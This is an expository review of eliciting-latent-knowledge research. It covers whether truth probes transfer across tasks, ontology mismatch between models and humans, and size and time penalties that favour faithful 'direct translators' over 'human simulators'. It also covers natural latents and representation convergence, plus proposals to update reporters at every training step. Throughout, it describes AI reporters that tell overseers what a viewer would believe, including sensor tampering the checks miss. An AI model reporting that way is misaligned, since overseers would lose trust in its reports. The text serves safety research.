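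Results on the quirky models are more mixed. Trained on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard ones, less than any of the five supervised methods. The main attraction of CCS is that it needs no labels, so the researchers could also train it on all the questions, including the hard ones. Its recovery then dropped to 15 per cent. But CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, and its score on easy questions predicted its score on Bob's hard ones well. Mallen and colleagues think a supervised method with that property would be valuable, because a developer could then use easy questions to learn something about its performance on hard ones.

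### Whether truth has one direction

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition would require a truth direction found on one subject to work on others. The results of three studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict on whether language models meet it.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are the most optimistic. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, they trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on other material in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam and trivia questions, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. As a practical test, Bao and colleagues had the model generate 20 answers to each trivia question, and about 55 per cent of the answers were correct. The probe accepted about 80 per cent of the answers, and 64 per cent of those were correct, which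 is a real improvement but still leaves more than a third wrong.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They had a model answer questions from seven sets and trained a separate probe on each set to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Then they compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred fairly well between sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six sets at once didn't work properly on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions.

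Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe that works on easy cases also works on hard ones depends on the layer and the task. Probes could separate true from false statements in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and counting. Early-layer probes ranked negated statements backwards, while a probe trained on simple facts at layer 25 worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts. That probe still did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

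| Study | What the probe judges | Layer | Worked on | Failed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Statements and answers, after training on statements | One, chosen because true and false lay furthest apart | Compound statements, exam and trivia questions | Negated statements on two of six topics |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Mainly the last | Other general-knowledge questions | Different subjects, such as biology and mathematics |
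| Poulis and colleagues | Statements | All | Negated and paired facts, from the middle layers on | Counting, multi-step arithmetic |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Bao and colleagues say that a probe generalizes if its AUROC is above 0.5, which only means that it beats guessing. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on counting within a list of two cities, which a model can do by checking two facts separately, and it scored 0.57 on lists of five. They reported this as a failure, but it would be a success by Bao and colleagues' standard. Azizian and colleagues use "near-orthogonal" loosely. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in their 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of around 0.02. Similarity between probes explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how much performance a probe lost on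 a new task.

The choice of layer to probe probably accounts for some of the trouble with negation. According to Azizian and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier type of supervised probe lost roughly 20 per cent of its accuracy when statements were negated. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models, because more capable models did better with the same probes. But they probed each model at only one layer, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat version of that model, Poulis and colleagues found two directions at layer 12 that each explain about a third of the variation related to truth. One tracks truth in all statements, and the other reverses for negated ones. In later layers, the first direction dominates. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues found might therefore disappear if the models were probed a few layers later.

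Azizian and colleagues also trained their probes to detect whether an answer is correct, which can differ from whether the model believes it. When a model believes its wrong answer, a faithful reporter should call the answer true, but the training data label it as incorrect. The probes therefore learn to spot likely mistakes, and signs of uncertainty or of a hard question may be more useful for that than the model's belief. Such signs could easily differ between biology and arithmetic even if the model represented truth the same way in both. Bao and colleagues' trivia test also counts faithful readings of mistaken beliefs as errors.

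These differences can't explain the failure on counting, because Poulis and colleagues compared probes in the same model, at the same layer, using statements about the same cities. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on other lists of five, so a linear probe could recover much of the answer, but the probe trained on lists of two still missed most of it. Transfer also seems to be lopsided. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations scored 0.96 on simple facts, while probes trained on simple facts did badly on counting.

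Even the wording around a statement can affect a probe's accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual statements, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy at some layers. A probe that does well on bare statements may therefore do worse when the model is asked to judge them.

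If a probe can be nearly perfect on one kind of question and useless on another, how much a test shows depends on the number of kinds it covers as well as the number of questions. Suppose a probe trained on simple facts passed on seven other kinds of question, with thousands of items in each. If we treat the kinds as independent draws from a larger pool, the calculation that gave 0.1 per cent for 3,000 questions gives 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 per cent, so the probe could still fail on about a third of the untested kinds.

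Even that figure holds only if the untested kinds resemble the tested ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs. People can look up or work out the answers to the questions in all three studies, so a human simulator with access to the same reference books would also pass every transfer test on them.

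## How a model's concepts can change as it becomes more capable

Those transfer tests changed the questions but used the same model. After a capability jump, the concepts the model uses to represent the answers may have changed too. An ontology is the set of concepts a model or person uses to represent the world, and two ontologies are mismatched when a concept in one has no ready counterpart in the other. One example is the SmartVault predictor that has a node for every point in space but none for the diamond.

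### Kinds of mismatch

The easiest mismatch to picture is one in which the model describes the world at a lower level than people do, for example by tracking atoms instead of solid objects and flowing liquids. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building simplified examples but don't think it is very likely.

A model could also work at a higher level, without using human concepts. It might make long-term forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual wants or believes. A reporter could in theory derive an individual's beliefs from those principles. But the model would also be good at predicting what individuals say, and the reporter might learn to rely on those predictions instead.

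Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognize some internal structures but fail to recognize many others. Such models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or part of their computation may have no short explanation. In 2021 they also thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

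### Cells and gliders

The lower-level mismatch can be made precise in the Game of Life, a simulated world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce recognizable objects, such as the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

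In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, people observe the cells only through sensors that count how many are live in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. When one block's count drops by five and a neighboring block's count rises by five, people infer that a small object has crossed the border. They know a few types of object by size and movement, and they call anything confusing "active" or "stable".

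The predictor has learned the rules. It takes possible histories of all the cells, discards those that conflict with the counts so far, and forecasts later counts from the rest. Suppose three histories remain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and someone asks whether there is a glider at a certain place. The direct translator stores the glider's cell pattern and looks for it there in each history. If it finds the pattern in the first and third, it answers 0.7. The human simulator uses only the predicted counts and gives the probability that people would assign after seeing them. If some other arrangement of cells changes the counts exactly as a glider would, the simulator reports a glider even though the translator does not.

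Christiano and colleagues describe only a predictor that computes cells, but another could compute gliders. It would keep a list of gliders with their positions and headings, and move each glider one square along its diagonal every four steps. As long as nothing collides, both predictors forecast the same counts. They use different modes of prediction, meaning different internal methods for predicting the same events.

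Suppose a capability jump replaces one mode with the other. A direct translator built for the cells searches for a pattern of five live cells in a predictor that no longer has cells, so its answers become meaningless. A human simulator reads only the predicted counts, so it keeps working as before. Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. To find a diamond, the translator might check whether the 38th and the 187th variables are equal, which works only while they keep their meanings.

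They hoped to exploit this difference by penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. Their counterexample is a human simulator that avoids the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. Without the penalty, training does not favor this behavior. So if a frozen reporter keeps giving sensible answers after a capability jump, the concepts it reads may have survived, or it may be a human simulator that never read the predictor's concepts. Its stability therefore doesn't prove that it is faithful.

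### When translation costs more than imitation

Retraining can replace a broken translator, but the new reporter may be of a different kind. Suppose developers choose the reporter with the lowest value of

question-answering loss + λ × size

where size is the number of bits needed to write the reporter down and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice they would use a stand-in for size, such as the sum of the squared weights. Since the two reporters have the same loss in training, the smaller one wins. The breaker's objection to this penalty was that the translator can outgrow the simulator, and it rests on what each has to contain:

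1. The human simulator needs the human's model of the world, a way of reasoning with it, and a way of reading the predicted footage. The first two are the same size whatever the predictor is like, and the third can stay small.
2. The direct translator needs a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. These rules can get longer as the predictor's description moves further from the human one, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long.

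For example, suppose a reporter has to report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the rule for counting people is fairly short. The rule gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer still if it represents atoms, and longest if it represents fields.

With invented numbers, suppose that the simulator costs 10,000 bits and the translator costs 2,000 bits plus 1,500 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's variables and human concepts:

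| Layers | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | The penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 3 | 6,500 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 5 | 9,500 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 6 | 11,000 | 10,000 | Simulator |
| 10 | 17,000 | 10,000 | Simulator |

A developer who tested the method on predictors with up to five layers would find that it worked every time. The result reverses at six layers, and the developer could not tell from the earlier tests how close the reversal was.

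By training a separate reporter for each question, the developer could delay the point at which the translator needs more bits than the simulator. A translator that answers only one question needs rules for only a few concepts. Suppose it takes 200 bits plus 150 per layer. The simulator still needs the whole human model to answer even that question well, so it still takes 10,000 bits, and the translator stays smaller up to 65 layers. Christiano and colleagues accept that this helps, but if the translator's growth has no limit, it will still eventually need more bits than the simulator.

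The problem is worse if the predictor forecasts human behavior, because it then already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse. If pointing to that model took 1,000 bits, the simulator would take fewer bits to specify than the original translator, even with no layers at all. This case seems more realistic for language models, which learn from human writing. Christiano and colleagues focus on a simulator with its own model of people because it is harder to defeat. Stopping the reporter from reusing the predictor's model would not affect it.

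The argument is weakest in assuming that greater capability adds layers. A model can become much more capable by learning more facts or reasoning for longer while keeping its old variable for diamonds, in which case the translator doesn't grow. Christiano and colleagues concede that their example isn't particularly realistic and can't continue forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex, but they think other sorts of mismatch could have the same effect.

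A simple predictor doesn't guarantee a short translator. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* puts the rules of the Game of Life at perhaps 200 bits, but a correlation in the game might have no explanation except the behavior of a particular pattern of 250 cells. A translator that has to recognize this pattern must store all of it. People who know the pattern only as a large object that moves in a straight line need far less information. The important quantity is the distance between the cell-level description and the human one, and nobody has measured how it changes as real networks become more capable.

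### Charging for time

Developers could penalize computation time instead of size. To answer a question, the simulator has to run human reasoning on the footage, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But looking things up takes longer in a larger predictor. If it has ten trillion variables, almost any question might require reading a great many of them.

Comparing computation time still favors the translator in a way that comparing size doesn't. The simulator's size is fixed, but it could spend almost unlimited time trying to draw better conclusions from the evidence. A more capable predictor has already drawn more of these conclusions, and the translator can reuse them, so the translator's advantage might grow as the predictor becomes more capable.

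Whether a penalty on computation time favors the translator over the simulator depends on the training questions. If people can answer all of them quickly, the simulator takes the same short time regardless of the predictor's size, and translation is slower once the predictor is large enough. Harder questions help only if the predictor has already answered them. Recovering an encrypted message, for example, is too hard for the predictor as well, so both reporters fail. The developers would need correctly labeled questions that take a long time to answer from the footage but that the predictor has already answered. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone could build such a training set, and they considered this approach much more hopeful than a penalty on size.

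"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for the part of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it produces the finished footage, so a reporter under this penalty should prefer to read the earlier result. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to think the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A reporter that has learned to stop as soon as either the diamond's safety or the viewers' belief in it is certain will say at that point that the diamond is safe.

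### Concepts that any good predictor might share

The size argument holds only if the model's concepts keep moving away from ours. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that they will. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that opposes the hypothesis, summarizes it as the claim that some compact descriptions of the world capture what matters for prediction so well that we should expect a wide variety of minds to converge on them. If "diamond" is one of these, a more capable predictor should keep a variable for diamonds even if it also tracks every atom.

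Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent can count on finding its concept in another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that once you know it, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

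P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The first agent's variable Λ is a natural latent if it is also redundant, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. A standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion reveals the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

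The theorem is that the second agent's variable then determines the first agent's, however strange the second agent's concepts are. Anything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the second agent's variable. Either one reveals the temperature, so they share it, and the second agent's variable must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, and the first agent can recover its concept in both cases only if each observable is enough on its own to determine that concept.

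This is a good reply to the fear of messy mismatches, because it shows that a network with no recognizable internal structure may still have to contain some human concepts. It is a weaker reply to the size argument, because the theorem guarantees that a function from the AI's variables to the human concept exists but doesn't limit its length. A function that averages the energy of molecules to get a temperature is short. One that recognizes a pattern of 250 cells is longer, and if the function were too long, a size penalty would still favor the human simulator.

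The requirement that both agents make the same predictions also matters after a capability jump, because the AI should then predict many things better than people do. The theorem allows the AI and people to disagree on some predictions, but its guarantee covers only concepts that explain observations they still predict the same way.

Rare cases are a further difficulty. The conditions seldom hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version for concepts that nearly meet them, with errors measured as average uncertainty. Suppose two cameras always show a diamond, but in one run out of 1,000 a thief has fooled both. Someone who has seen either camera's footage has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence is very nearly redundant. But an AI whose concepts lumped flawless fakes together with real diamonds would leave the same 0.011 bits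 of uncertainty. A guarantee that tolerates an error of that size can't rule this AI out, even though the owner wants a reporter in order to catch fakes.

### Whether capable models converge

If good predictors share concepts, different networks should represent things more similarly as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work of Huh and colleagues as evidence that such convergence is largely the default.

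Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide the most detailed re-examination in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Following Huh and colleagues' procedure, they ran 1,024 pictures through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models, then compared the activations in 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They used several measures of similarity. One finds the ten items closest to each item in each model and counts how many appear in both models' lists. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of all the items.

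Unrelated models also score above zero, and Gröger and colleagues showed that this chance score can rise with model size. For the nearest-neighbor measure, the chance score is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever the size of the models. For CKA, it grows with the length of the activation vectors, which in the largest models was eight times the number of items. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so two 12-layer models have 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

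To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and computed the best match after each shuffle. They then rescaled the real score against a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed:

corrected score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Before the correction, both measures showed similarity to the vision models rising with the language models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation between ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared local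 neighborhoods.

Whether the overall arrangement of models' representations converges is still an open question, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting for the use of a maximum over layers can itself make the CKA trend disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that CKA and nearest-neighbor measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. The nearest-neighbor trend has held up best so far, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports a link between similarity and performance only for the nearest-neighbor measure.

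Even real similarity may come from something other than shared understanding. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were even more similar than trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. As in Sutter and colleagues' work on alignment maps, the random networks show that a high score needn't reflect anything the models have learned.

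High similarity between the old and new models would not guarantee that a frozen probe still works. Rotating all of a model's activation vectors together changes neither the items' nearest neighbors nor CKA, but it moves the truth direction. Two models could therefore get a perfect similarity score while a probe trained on one did no better than guessing on the other. Retraining the probe would fix that. A more serious problem is that these scores are averages over a thousand or so ordinary pictures and captions, so two models could match closely on them and still represent a rare case, such as a sensor that a thief has covered, quite differently.

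### From other models to people

None of these comparisons measures how close a model's concepts are to a person's. Models' concepts could become more like each other's while becoming less like ours. Similarly, physicists agree that distant events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, which makes their concept of simultaneity less like the everyday one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes the inference from convergence to a single underlying reality, and inferring that models are converging on human concepts needs separate evidence for the same reason.

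Wentworth and Lorell note that current networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if the possible meanings weren't already obvious to them. Both observations make it likely that a more capable model will still have some counterpart of "diamond" or "person". But today's models learn largely from what people have written and photographed, so their overlap with human concepts may partly reflect the data. That overlap is weaker evidence about a model that has learned mostly from experiments or from working with other AI systems.

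A model can also share a concept with people but classify a particular case differently. Suppose two advanced predictors both represent flawlessly faked footage as a theft. They would agree with each other but disagree with every human viewer, who would group the footage with scenes of a safe diamond. On a measure of similarity to human judgments, they would score worse than a predictor that wrongly represented the diamond as safe. Yet they would be using the owner's concept of theft, and a direct translator could report the theft.

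## Updating the reporter at every step of training

The main constructive proposal is to update the reporter throughout training. Gradient descent changes a predictor in many small steps, so developers can adjust the reporter after each one, while the predictor still closely resembles the version the reporter already reads. If they wait until a capability jump is over and then train a new reporter, it has to account for the whole change at once.

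Christiano usually asks whether developers who have a good reporter for the predictor before a single step of gradient descent can find a good one for the predictor after it. If they always can, and they start with a good reporter, then by induction they can keep one until training ends by updating it at every step. A capability jump made of gradient steps needs no special treatment, because it is just a stretch of training in which the steps achieve more than usual. The argument doesn't cover gains that a model makes outside gradient descent.

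### A sequence of reporters

In 2022, Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposing a concrete version of this idea. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ, with a reporter for each, R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ. Instead of penalizing the size of each reporter, they would penalize its difference from the one before. Rₖ₊₁ is then the reporter with the lowest value of

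question-answering loss + λ × (bits needed to turn Rₖ into Rₖ₊₁)

Since a direct translator and a human simulator have the same loss, the penalty has to separate them, and that requires two assumptions:

1. R₁ is a direct translator. This is plausible if M₁ is so simple that looking up its answer takes fewer bits, or less time, than simulating a person.
2. Each predictor is so similar to the last that updating the translator takes fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. A replacement always costs at least a fixed amount, because it has to bring in a model of human reasoning. An update costs less the closer together the predictors are.

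With the invented figures used earlier, a penalty on total size selects the simulator at six layers, where the translator takes 11,000 bits and the simulator takes 10,000. But a developer who already has the five-layer translator can extend it by adding 1,500 bits, while replacing it with the simulator would take 10,000. These two numbers are the same when adding a layer at 10 layers or at 100, so a penalty on changes keeps selecting the translator long after its total size has passed 10,000 bits.

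The same figures show how much the predictor may change between updates:

| Layers added since the last update | Bits to update the translator | Bits to switch to a simulator | The penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 6 | 9,000 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 7 | 10,500 | 10,000 | Simulator |
| 10 | 15,000 | 10,000 | Simulator |

A developer would keep the translator by updating the reporter throughout training, but could lose it in a single capability jump by updating the reporter only when a new model comes out.

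The margin is much smaller if the reporter needs only 1,000 bits to reuse the predictor's model of people. Even a one-layer update would then take more bits than a switch. If the layer were spread over ten updates of 150 bits, each update would again take fewer bits than a switch, but this works only if the predictor acquires the layer gradually and a partial translation is somewhat useful at every stage.

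Developers also have to choose the reporters one at a time. If they chose the whole sequence together to minimize the total change, they would favor an early switch to a simulator. Ten layers of updates would take 15,000 bits, while the switch would take 10,000 and almost none afterwards, because a simulator doesn't depend on the predictor's concepts.

ARC compares the proposal to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers. They expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates and switching to dishonesty would take a bigger one.

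The first assumption is easier to check because M₁ is weak enough for people to understand most of what it does. M₁ is also less likely than a later predictor to contain a good model of people that the reporter could use. But a reporter can only start out faithful about things the predictor already represents. If M₁ doesn't represent transistors, R₁ has no translation of them to preserve. When a later predictor does represent them, the reporter needs new rules, and its past faithfulness about diamonds doesn't guarantee that those rules will be faithful.

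It is also unclear how to measure a small change. Sam Marks won a prize for a related proposal, which penalizes a reporter whose answers differ a lot between two situations that the predictor represents almost identically. For example, a thief might raise a fake picture in front of the camera in 1 second, then in 0.5 seconds, then in 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up entirely between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator abruptly changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the description but reverses its meaning, so a direct translator also has to change its answers abruptly. Similarly, a gradient step could move the weights only slightly but change what some of the predictor's variables mean.

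### A second mode of prediction

ARC's counterexample to the sequence of reporters is a predictor that develops a second mode of prediction. In the Game of Life, for example, one mode is based on cells and another on gliders, and there may be nothing halfway between them. The SmartVault predictor might begin with an object mode, which tracks solid objects such as the diamond, the thief and the photograph over the lens. It might later develop a signal mode, which tracks voltages in the camera, alarms and actuators, and has no variable for any object.

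The predictor doesn't have to change from one to the other overnight. It can average their forecasts:

forecast = (1 − w) × object-mode forecast + w × signal-mode forecast

Training raises the weight w in steps of 0.01, so the predicted footage changes smoothly. The translator can't grow gradually in the same way. To report what the signal mode represents about the diamond, it needs the same complete set of rules for finding diamonds among voltages whether w is 0.01 or 0.9.

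Suppose these rules take 12,000 bits and a human simulator for the signal mode takes 10,000. The penalty then favors the simulator, which also becomes worth adding sooner. Suppose also that λ is 0.00001 per bit, and that a reporter that ignores the signal mode has an extra loss of w on the labeled questions. Adding the simulator raises the penalty by 0.10, so it lowers the total of loss and penalty once w passes 0.10. Adding the translator raises the penalty by 0.12, so it would lower the total only once w passed 0.12. By then the simulator already answers the labeled questions correctly, leaving no loss for the translator to remove.

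The resulting reporter is faithful in only one mode. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the object mode represents the photograph, and the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. If a thief feeds false voltages into the camera's circuits, only the signal mode represents what happened, so the reporter answers as a viewer would, that the diamond is safe. ARC considers this kind of mixture the likely outcome, where the reporter translates or simulates depending on how the predictor represents the knowledge.

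As w approaches 1, the signal mode dominates and the faithful part of the reporter matters less and less. The developers end up with a human simulator even though no single update replaced the translator. Extending the simulator to any further mode would also take fewer bits, because the reporter now contains a model of human reasoning. If the extension to a third mode took 500 bits, it would incur a smaller penalty than even a 2,000-bit translator.

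The counterexample works only if the new mode is separate and also takes many bits to translate. If the rules for the signal mode took only 6,000 bits, the penalty would select them and the reporter would stay faithful through the change.

### Whether the predictor would translate between its modes

ARC considered the reply that a predictor might develop intermediate modes that work better than an average of two separate forecasts. A reporter could then follow the change in smaller steps. For example, a predictor for the Game of Life might track gliders in some regions and cells in others, converting gliders into cells when it needs more detail.

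A SmartVault predictor might connect its modes for a similar reason. If the object mode represents a thief reaching for the camera's cable, the signal mode needs that information to forecast the voltage. This requires converting objects into voltages, but a reporter whose existing rules work on objects needs a conversion from voltages to objects. If the predictor has learned one, the reporter might use it for 500 bits and then apply the rules it already has, which takes far fewer bits than adding a simulator.

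ARC answered that its counterexample already assumes that translating between the two modes is more complicated than either mode. That makes it easy to assume as well that the predictor gains more by using the same bits for the new mode than by learning to translate. The new mode keeps improving until it replaces the old one, so the predictor never needs to translate between them.

This is a further pessimistic assumption, and ARC offers no evidence that it holds for real networks. It is most believable when the new mode can eventually forecast everything by itself. If each mode can do something the other can't, the predictor benefits from passing information between them, so an internal translator becomes more likely. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did badly on counting, which suggests that one network can represent truth in partly different forms for different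 tasks. The result doesn't show whether the network converts between those forms.

### Updating an explanation alongside the model

ARC later applied the induction to explanations, meaning mathematical accounts of why a model behaves as it does. An explanation would probably be far too long for a person to follow. It has to be specific enough to distinguish a predictor that expects a real diamond in front of the camera from one that expects someone to tamper with the picture. Developers would judge it by how well it accounts for the model's behavior, so they wouldn't need people to label the hard cases.

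ARC considered a training procedure that tries random changes to a model and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose the developers have a good explanation of the model at step N. The induction from step N to step N + 1 works if they can update the explanation with a change no larger than the change to the model. They could then search for the explanation while they train the model.

An explanation can take more bits than the rules behind the behavior, as the Game of Life shows, so the length of the rules alone doesn't bound the length of the explanation. ARC therefore proposed a weaker bound that also counts the computation needed to run the model. For example, gliders can noticeably affect a Game of Life simulation only if they often emerge in it by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find them just as quickly. ARC conjectured that, in general, finding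 an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model, but it had neither a strong argument for this nor a compelling counterexample.

Every version of the induction also needs an efficient way to tell safe plans from tampering, a problem that the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines further. If no efficient test exists, a single update could fail even with perfect labels for every situation, because training could not produce a reporter that matches them. ARC thinks there would then be a deep sense in which the model doesn't know it is tampering with the sensors.

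By 2026, watching the training process had become a central part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of that plan, gives an argument from cryptography for this. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished network were that unreadable, analyzing its weights would be hopeless, but an observer who watched training could still record each new piece of structure as it appeared.

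Under this plan, whenever the model learns a fact, developers also give it to a separate program that estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. If a harmful plan later depends on a chemical reaction that no human knows about, the program can still factor the reaction into its estimate. This resembles updating a reporter at every step, but the methods are at an early stage. According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way.

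David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that explanations can keep pace with training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he imagines a model that knows apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search for better explanations might use up its allotted compute working out Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know, before it explains anything relevant to deception.

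Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer expects to have to choose which behaviors to explain. For a trillion-parameter model, it hopes to learn one explanation of roughly the same size over the course of training and use it to answer typical questions about the model. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he called the idea that explaining a behavior is not too much harder than finding it a much riskier bet, with a less than even chance of being right. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

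### How errors add up

In a mathematical induction every step is certain. An update that only usually works becomes less dependable the more often developers repeat it. Suppose that each update has a 0.999 chance of turning a faithful reporter into another faithful one, independently of all the others. The chance that the reporter is still faithful after 1,000 updates is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If each update independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the reporter unfaithful, and later updates don't repair it, the chance that it is still faithful is about 90 per cent after 100 updates and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000. To be 95 per cent sure of a faithful reporter after 1,000 updates, developers would need a failure rate of about 1 in 19,500 per update. For 100,000 updates, they would need about 1 in 2 million.

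Halving the size of the steps therefore helps only if it cuts the chance of failure per step by more than half, because developers then need twice as many steps. This happens in the example with layers, where training always selects the translator if the steps are small enough. It may not happen with a new mode, because the translator needs all the new rules at once however small the steps are.

A later update is also unlikely to undo a failure. Once the reporter is a simulator, turning it back into a translator means learning the whole translator again, which in the example would take 17,000 bits at ten layers. The simulator answers the labeled questions just as well, so training doesn't favor the switch.

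The 37 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that the updates fail independently. If each of the 1,000 updates has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing but the failures are related, the chance that all of them succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9 per cent. It is 99.9 per cent if the updates all succeed or fail together, and 0 if exactly one update fails in every training run.

ARC's counterexample suggests that failures would cluster around new modes. Suppose 997 of 1,000 updates carry no risk, but each of the other three adds a mode and has a 30 per cent chance of introducing a simulator. The reporter then has about a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) of staying faithful. This is close to the result for 1,000 equally risky updates, but developers who could recognize a new mode would have only three updates to examine closely.

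The risk that an update makes the reporter unfaithful could also rise during a capability jump. Suppose it is 0.01 per cent for each of the first 900 updates and 1 per cent for each of the last 100, when the predictor is changing fastest. A developer who measured the risk accurately over the first 900 updates and assumed it would stay constant would expect a 90 per cent chance of finishing with a faithful reporter, but the true chance is about 33 per cent.

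### What a check between steps could catch

Developers could test the reporter after each update and restore a saved copy of the predictor and reporter if it failed. Suppose the tests catch 90 per cent of failures of every kind, and developers can then redo the update correctly. Undetected failures fall from 1 in 1,000 updates to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a faithful reporter after 1,000 updates rises from 37 to 90 per cent. But if the tests never catch one kind of failure that makes up half the total, the chance can't rise above 61 per cent, even if they catch all the others.

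Testing the reporter on questions with known answers would show whether a belief has moved, but not whether the reporter has added a human simulator for a new mode. Staged thefts that no viewer can detect would be more informative, but only if they involve the new mode. A reporter that is faithful in the object mode would keep passing tests in which a photograph is taped over the lens. To catch its failure in the signal mode, developers would have to stage a theft that involves false voltages, so they would need to know that this mode exists and what it tracks.

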